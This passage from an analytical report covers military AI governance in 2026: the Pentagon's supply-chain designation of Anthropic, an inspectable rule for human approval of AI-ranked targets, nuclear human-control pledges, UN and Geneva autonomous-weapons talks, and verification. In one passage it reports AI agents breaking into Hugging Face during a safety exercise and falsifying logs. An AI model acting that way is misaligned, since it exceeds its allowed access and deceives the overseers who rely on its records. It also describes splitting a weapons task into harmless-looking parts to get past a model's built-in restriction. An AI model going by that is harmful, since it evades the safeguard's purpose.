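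Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a company's products from the department's systems and from contractors' work for the department. He signed the formal determination on 3 March, four days after announcing the decision. The label does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government.

Two courts have reached different results because the Pentagon relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the government had acted unlawfully. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, she found that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" and could not articulate any basis for believing the company would sabotage its model.

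On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but thought they made no difference. Because Anthropic acknowledged that it builds restrictions into Claude, the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would alter the model to block work the department considered authorised and necessary. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law was meant to cover.

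Her distinction is sensible. A buyer who knows about a restriction can plan around it or choose another product, but a hidden restriction could make the product fail during a battle. The majority's concern is stronger for models that the supplier keeps updating, because a buyer who knows today's restrictions still doesn't know what next month's version will refuse.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he did not provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*,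 they said the designation was decided first and justified afterwards, and warned that it would discourage companies from building safeguards.

A think tank aligned with Trump backed the Pentagon, citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of advanced AI (Foretek 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse a rehearing, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The designation remains in force in the meantime.

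OpenAI accepted terms much closer to the Pentagon's. The extracts it published at the end of February allow the department to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI also kept its models on cloud servers, ran its own safety checks on them and involved staff with security clearances in the work.

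Anthropic's and OpenAI's limits on weapons sound alike, but Anthropic's exception would apply whatever the government's policy was, while OpenAI's depends on rules the government writes. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each target, so an autonomous weapon that had passed the senior review would seem to satisfy OpenAI's clause. OpenAI has said that its contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so weakening the directive later would not weaken the contract. That reference preserves only the prohibitions already in the 2023 directive.

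### Whether a company should set limits, and whether it could enforce them

The best argument for letting suppliers set limits is that they know their products. A company that has tested its model for years may know that the model confuses similar vehicles or becomes unreliable in long tasks. It may refuse to allow uses that depend on those abilities, just as an engine maker may refuse to certify an engine for an aircraft it was not built for. The government can still buy from someone else. Contract limits can also take effect within weeks, while the Senate's text has been pending since June.

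Letting suppliers set the limits would leave the decision to managers at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, whom voters did not choose. A company that could switch off a model during a war would have power over military operations without having to answer for the result. Different suppliers would also impose different limits, and an officer using five models could not be expected to remember them all.

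These objections are much stronger against an off-switch than against a refusal to sell. A reasonable compromise would let a company openly exclude certain uses before the contract begins, but not change or disable a working system without the government's agreement. Under Trump's memorandum, agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. It is unclear whether this wording allows a restriction that the government knew about and accepted. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, with exceptions of up to a year.

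Even a permitted limit may have little effect on the military. The same memorandum orders agencies to bring in models from several suppliers, so one company's refusal mainly affects which company gets the contract. Neither company's weapons clause covers the most important current use, either. Maven reportedly used Claude to rank targets in the Iran war, but people approved the strikes, so this was not a fully autonomous weapon.

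A company would also have difficulty detecting a breach. On a classified network, it may not see what users ask. If the military runs a copy on its own computers, the company may see nothing. A cloud service makes monitoring easier, and staff with clearances can look at suspicious requests, but the requests often don't show how the military will use the answers. "Rank these ten vehicles by military importance" looks the same whether an officer will read the ranking or a launcher will act on it automatically.

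A restriction built into the model has the same blind spot. It can block an explicit request to control a weapon, but a programmer could divide the job into parts that each look harmless. A contract could help by giving the company, or an independent auditor with a security clearance, access to diagrams of every system that receives the model's output. The Pentagon might reasonably refuse to show those to a supplier, so the auditor is the more realistic choice. In either case, the limit only supplements the law, because a company can't inspect the rest of a weapon or question its crew.

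### Turning a vague promise into a rule that an inspector can test

The Pentagon's assurance, reported by NDTV, that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" needs rewriting because an inspector could hardly ever prove it false. It doesn't specify who the human is, which decisions are critical, or what the person must know or do, so an officer who approves files in 20 seconds would satisfy it.

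For strikes on targets that software has proposed or ranked, a command could replace the promise with this rule:

1. **Named role.** No strike may go ahead until the target approval officer named in the operation order has approved that target.
2. **Minimum information.** Before deciding, the officer must open an image of the site no more than seven days old, the original source of the identification, a map of nearby civilian sites, and the strongest evidence against the target. The system must block approval until the officer has opened all four.
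3. **Power to refuse.** The officer may refuse the target or hold it for more evidence. Only a reviewer outside the officer's chain of command may overturn a refusal, and nobody may use the number of approvals to rate the officer.
4. **Logged reasons.** The system must record the software version, what the officer opened and for how long, the decision, and a reason in the officer's own words, whether the officer approved or refused.
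5. **Waivers.** The joint force commander may waive the second point for one target at a time, in writing. The inspector must receive the waiver within 24 hours.

A command could reasonably replace the seven-day limit with a longer one for a remote bunker and a much shorter one for a lorry. Under the rule, someone would have been shown a recent picture of the Minab school before the strike. A ship's captain would record the same kind of information when switching the ship's missile defence to automatic mode.

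The inspector can test each point. The operation order shows whether an officer was named, and the log shows whether that officer was on duty. To test the block, the inspector can submit a trial file with the image missing. The inspector can check the rest by drawing records at random. If one approval in 20 breaks the rule, a sample of 60 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one breach. If only one in 200 does, the inspector needs a sample of about 600 for the same chance. A missing record should count as a breach, because otherwise the easiest way to pass an inspection would be to stop keeping logs.

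Writing a reason for each target takes perhaps two minutes, so a thousand targets would need about 33 hours of work, or three officers each working one 12-hour shift. Commanders will object to the extra time, but it is modest for a large campaign. Their more serious objection will be that an enemy might steal the logs, which would reveal how the force chooses its targets. The logs need the same protection as the target files, which an enemy would want just as much.

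The Pentagon already writes rules this precise when it wants decisions made quickly. In September Hegseth signed a memo on weapons that shoot down drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, every approval step must have a deadline and someone responsible for it, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. A request unanswered for 30 days goes to the secretary's front office. Officials don't have to explain approvals, which may be right for buying defensive equipment, but they should have to explain approving a target.

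Some of the record-keeping exists as well. Pentagon guidance that took effect on 8 September requires teams that write software with AI to record the models, versions and main datasets they used, as MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports. A person must approve any AI-generated change to a function that affects safety. If targeting systems kept similar records, an inspector could find every target that a faulty version had proposed, not only the one reported in the news.

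The inspector should report to someone outside the command and read the reasons as well as count them. If officers give the same reason, word for word, for 400 approvals in a row, they are probably pasting it in after deciding, and the inspector should go and watch them work.

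## Agreeing limits with other states and checking them

An inspector who suspects that officers are pasting in their reasons can watch them work, but no state lets a rival's inspectors do that in its nuclear command posts. Since the New START treaty expired on 5 February 2026, the United States and Russia have had no treaty right to inspect each other's missiles either. A government trying to learn a rival's limits on nuclear AI therefore starts with the rival's public promises, so small differences in their wording matter a good deal.

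### The nuclear pledges compared

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed human control over nuclear weapons in some form. The quotations in the table come from the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

| Statement | Key words | The order | Warning and advice before it | Sending it and launching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Britain and France, August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" the decision | Implied | Yes | Yes |
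| US and China, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Yes | No | No |
| US, May 2026 | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions | Implied | Yes | Yes |
| Russia, 2026 | Human judgement plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Probably | Unclear | Unclear |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
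| Pakistan, reply to the UN | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |

The decision to use nuclear weapons may be a single act by one person on a telephone. Sensors, analysts and briefers inform that decision, and a coded message and launch crews execute it. If software assessed an alarm and recommended a strike, the president agreed, and the software sent the order straight to the missiles, that would satisfy the wording Biden and Xi agreed in 2024. But it would break the 2022 pledge on both informing and executing the decision.

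The narrow wording might even allow automatic retaliation, since a leader could claim to have made the decision by switching the system on. That claim is harder to make under the 2022 wording, which also requires human involvement in carrying out the decision. But the three governments left "critical" undefined, and having an officer only watch a screen might count as "involvement".

The American wording has also changed. In its May 2026 report to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States promised a human in the loop "in all cases", which seems to rule out exceptions. But the report dropped the earlier reference to "all actions critical to" the decision, so having one officer somewhere in the warning process might satisfy the new promise. A month later Trump rescinded the order that had made the older promise an instruction to American agencies.

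Russia's report to the same conference comes closer to a public commitment than anything Schwartz and Horowitz credited Russia with. In an unofficial translation, it refers to a "decisive role" for people in the whole field of nuclear weapons, but that wording doesn't identify any step that a machine may not perform. China's white paper of November 2025 calls for human control of "all relevant weapons systems" without singling out nuclear ones.

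India's wording became narrower during 2026. In February its foreign secretary spoke of decisions "regarding" nuclear weapons, which could include putting them on alert. In October its delegate told the United Nations only that humans should make the decision to use them, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Pakistan supports the principle and urges "all nuclear-weapon states" to endorse it, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty's definition of that term excludes Pakistan. Pakistan has still endorsed the 2024 summit document that repeats the wider "informing and executing" formula.

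The association lists no pledge from Israel or North Korea. North Korea's missing pledge is more worrying because its nuclear law already calls for an automatic strike if its command system is in danger.

### The United Nations vote and the summits

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems until states eliminate nuclear weapons. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies under which AI will not "autonomously initiate" decisions on nuclear use, and to explain voluntarily how they apply those policies.

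The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), six of the nine opponents were nuclear-armed: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Britain and France opposed a resolution that quotes their own pledge. The resolution's text suggests possible reasons for the opposition. It covers whole NC3 systems rather than particular actions, and a government might struggle to show human oversight of every filter inside a radar. It also ties the subject to complete nuclear disarmament. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, describes the resolution as a cautious step limited by rivalry and by the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

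That divide persisted in 2026. The Non-Proliferation Treaty conference ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press's *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). The American and Russian reports therefore remain separate national statements. The Assembly had put AI in nuclear command on its agenda for the autumn, and India made its October statement during that session. In early December, 75 states at a conference on the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for full human control of those weapons. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026), a report in Telugu.

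The United States and China have made more progress with each other, though on a different subject. At their September summit, Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on AI, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence", and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

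The two governments gave different accounts of the next meeting, on 19 November in Shenzhen. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that the leaders agreed humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which follows the official Chinese account, Xi says only that AI must always remain under human control. Washington can't hold Beijing to the American version unless Beijing confirms it. Even Bessent's account doesn't define a "major" action or mention nuclear command.

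Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin that day. In their declaration, printed in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but didn't mention AI. Xi also proposed a crisis-communication mechanism for the three powers, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. The leaders repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. All five permanent members of the Security Council had said the same in the White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022). Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks after that statement and has repeatedly made nuclear threats since.

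### The autonomous-weapons talks in Geneva

States negotiate on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. On 5 September 2026, its group of experts finished three years of work on the elements of a possible agreement. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text still treats human control and judgement as necessary for complying with the law of war, and restricts weapons that cannot comply.

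The text had been stronger that morning, before American and Russian diplomats had several safeguards removed during nearly 15 hours of revisions, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. One safeguard would have required people to review targets identified by AI before an attack. The delegations also deleted requirements for weapons to be "predictable" and "reliable" and for users to weigh ethical considerations. Human Rights Watch adds that the final text no longer covers design and development.

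Negotiators could have kept the review requirement and exempted only urgent defence against objects, since applying it to every target would outlaw a ship's automatic missile defence. Dropping "predictable" and "reliable" is harder to justify, because the Pentagon's own directive requires confidence that a weapon will work as expected. Negotiators could have defined both concepts, which Russia had objected to in 2024 as legally undefined.

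Supporters of a treaty want it soon because they expect armed forces to become dependent on autonomous weapons. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch joined Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots in asking for a one-year mandate to negotiate bans on some of these weapons and rules for the rest. The three groups worry about unlawful killings and attacks for which nobody is held responsible. By September, 76 states favoured negotiations. Seventy of them were parties to the convention. That is 55 per cent of its members, enough to win a vote but far short of consensus.

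The United States argues that the law of war already governs autonomous weapons, so it prefers something closer to guidelines. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) cites a senior diplomat who thought Washington's position had hardened over six months, and lists Russia, India and Turkey among the states that share that position. Existing law binds every commander, but it doesn't specify how large an area a weapon may search or for how long.

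The convention's review conference met in November and ended early on the 21st. It gave experts a two-year mandate to draw up an instrument by consensus and recommend whether it should be binding. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of The Guardian's reporting, reports that Russia led the opposition with delaying tactics from the first day. American diplomats looked for a text everyone could accept but hesitated over a binding one. More than 100 states wanted new law, and China was at least open to a protocol. Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which are all developing autonomous weapons, preferred a non-binding agreement.

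The Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity. It pointed out that in October, 163 states in a General Assembly committee had backed a call to negotiate an instrument, Anews reported. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, considered the mandate a significant achievement because it keeps a binding treaty possible. Both assessments are fair, but any decision at the end of the two years will need consensus, the same rule that let Russia block a stronger mandate.

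The supporters could instead negotiate elsewhere, as states did to ban cluster munitions in 2008. That would avoid the veto, and a treaty might influence which weapons its members buy or allow on their territory. But the United States, Russia and China, the largest military powers, never joined the cluster-munitions ban and might not join a treaty on autonomous weapons either. It seems sensible to use the two years to settle numerical limits on area, duration and targets, because states will need them in any agreement, binding or not, wherever they sign it.

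### What one state can check about another

Inspectors can use satellite images to count the missile silos that a treaty limits, but not to check a drone's software. Even if an inspector examined a drone and found that it couldn't attack without an officer's approval, a technician could load a different program the next day, and a thousand drones could be running it a day later.

Cryptography could help a little. A state could give its rival a digital fingerprint of a drone's program, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the code. After a disputed attack, the state could produce the program, and the rival could confirm that it matched the fingerprint. This wouldn't prove that the drone had been running that program during the attack, and the state might refuse to reveal the code.

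Even a shared promise to keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) would be hard to interpret. Su and colleagues point out that in China the term refers mainly to the software of technical command systems, while the American definition also includes the infrastructure for monitoring, planning and directing forces. Chinese and American officials could therefore sign the same promise but exclude AI from different systems. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states identify the particular features of AI systems they find destabilising, and begin with goals they can reach quickly.

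Several modest measures would still give a rival some information:

| Measure | What a rival could learn | What could remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign observers at a weapons test | Whether the weapon stops at its boundary or after losing contact | The software that the force would use in war |
| Published procedures | Who is supposed to decide, and on what evidence | Whether officers follow them |
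| Observed exercises | How long people take between an alarm and an order | A faster wartime procedure |
| A unilateral declaration | Exactly what the state has ruled out | Whether it complies |
| An exchange of fail-safe findings | Common faults and how to repair them | Faults that still exist |
| Notification of incidents | That the state calls an event an error | Whether it was one |
| A hotline | An explanation within minutes | Whether the explanation is true |

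Observers learn most from a weapons test if they control part of it. For example, they could cut a drone's radio link at moments they choose and see whether the drone flies home. If it did so in all 20 trials, they could be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than 14 per cent of the time under those conditions. That is weak evidence of reliability, but it would show that the state has built the return function and is willing to have it tested.

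A state could stage one slow nuclear exercise for foreign observers, with officers conferring for ten minutes before any order, but it would be harder to keep this up year after year. If every exercise were slow, its crews would be badly prepared for the faster procedure it was hiding. A rival's intelligence service also watches exercises it hasn't been invited to, and can compare their pace with what observers were shown.

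Declarations are more useful when they are specific. "Humans will remain in control" is so vague that it is almost impossible to show a breach. If a government declared that no AI may recommend a strike option during an alert, a leaked manual or a former officer could reveal a breach, and its parliament could ask about it. Russia and China have fewer ways for a breach to come to light, so the same declaration is less reassuring from them.

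States can exchange some fail-safe findings without revealing their weak points. For example, a government could recommend that a rival adopt NORAD's precaution of testing software at a separate site, which would make both sides safer. The government should withhold details of any fault it hasn't repaired, since the rival's hackers would also read the findings.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo explains that before the two governments can notify each other of serious AI incidents, each must require its own companies to report them and then agree with the other on a threshold for passing them on. He expects one trigger to be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. This kind of breach happened recently, when nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise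 and tried to conceal it by falsifying logs. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thinks any incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union offers a model for the nuclear case. It requires each side to notify the other immediately if its warning systems detect unidentified objects, or show signs of interference, that could create a risk of nuclear war. China is not a party, but a similar agreement with it could also cover uncrewed vehicles that have stopped obeying commands and false alarms caused by AI. The notifying state might be lying, so its message should include something the other side can check, such as a stray vessel's position and the time at which it will switch off. If the vessel keeps moving after that time, the recipient has reason to doubt the message.

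A hotline works only if the other side answers. China's defence ministry declined a call from the US secretary of defense in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Calls are also too slow for the last minutes of a nuclear alarm and are much more useful earlier in a crisis.

### Why one weakly verified agreement held and another failed

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit but doesn't let anyone inspect a satellite before launch. No state is known to have stationed a nuclear weapon in orbit. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, one of its leading sponsors, secretly expanded its germ-weapons programme after signing. An accidental release of anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people in 1979. Moscow blamed tainted meat and didn't admit the truth until 1992.

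The ban on bombs in orbit and the ban on germ weapons differed most in how much a state could gain by cheating. A bomb in orbit passes over its target only at certain times and is harder to maintain than a missile in a silo, so neither superpower gave up much by forgoing it. Soviet leaders evidently thought germ weapons were worth having, particularly if the other side had given them up. Germ weapons were also easier to hide, because a laboratory growing bacteria for weapons looks much like one making vaccines, whereas other countries can track every satellite even if they can't see inside it.

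The treaty on space has had problems. The Soviet Union developed a missile that would travel only part of the way around the Earth, which arguably kept it within the treaty's wording. In 2024, according to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*, Russia was one of four states to vote against a resolution affirming the ban. The United States had earlier accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites. Even a ban that requires states to give up little can come under strain when one of them finds a new use for the weapon.

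Inspections don't rule out concealment either. Inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 chemical-weapons production facilities that Syria declared, yet in September 2024 their organisation still couldn't consider the declaration accurate and complete. Confirming that a state has destroyed what it declared is much easier than proving that it has nothing else.

A ban on letting machines launch nuclear weapons would resemble the ban on placing them in orbit, because states whose forces can survive an attack have little to gain by cheating. Other states could not see whether they complied, but this matters less than the weak incentive to cheat. A ban on AI that tracks submarines would be more like the ban on biological weapons, because the software could be decisive in a war and is easy to disguise as ocean research. An unverified agreement on launch is therefore more likely to hold than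 one on tracking.

### When to hold back alone

Suppose a state gains *S* from its own restraint whatever its rival does, mainly through fewer accidents. It gains a further *G* if the rival holds back too, and loses *L* if the rival doesn't. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worthwhile when:

*S* + *pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*

If *S* is 1, *G* is 3 and *L* is 2, the state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that its rival will do the same. If *S* is larger than *L*, it should hold back even if it is certain the rival will cheat. Verification can help by raising *p* and by reducing *L*, since a state that discovers cheating early loses less before it responds.

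*S* is clearly larger than *L* for machine launch when a state has a secure second-strike force. The same is probably true of letting a language model advise a leader during an alarm, because a rival's use of one doesn't make the state's own advice any worse. *S* is also larger for strikes on buildings, where a state loses little by delaying for careful review. For a ship facing a volley of missiles, *L* is the loss of the ship, so a captain should not give up automatic defence in the hope that the enemy will do the same.

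Tracking submarines is a harder case, because a rival can't see that a state hasn't written the tracking software and will probably assume it has. The state would do better to seek limits on things both sides can observe, such as how close uncrewed vessels may come to the other side's submarine bases.

Because software is quick to install, a state can test an automatic mode, lock it, and restore it within hours if its rival cheats. This makes *L* smaller, and the state gives up less by holding back. But the rival will distrust a lock that can be undone quickly, so the state's caution does more for its own safety than for the rival's goodwill.

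One state's voluntary restraint has occasionally led another to follow. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its land-based short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical ones from its ships, without waiting for a treaty. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. The two sides arranged no inspections, and American officials later doubted that Russia had done everything it promised. The United States still benefited, because it had little use left for most of the weapons it gave up and no longer had to guard them on ships and at bases around the world.
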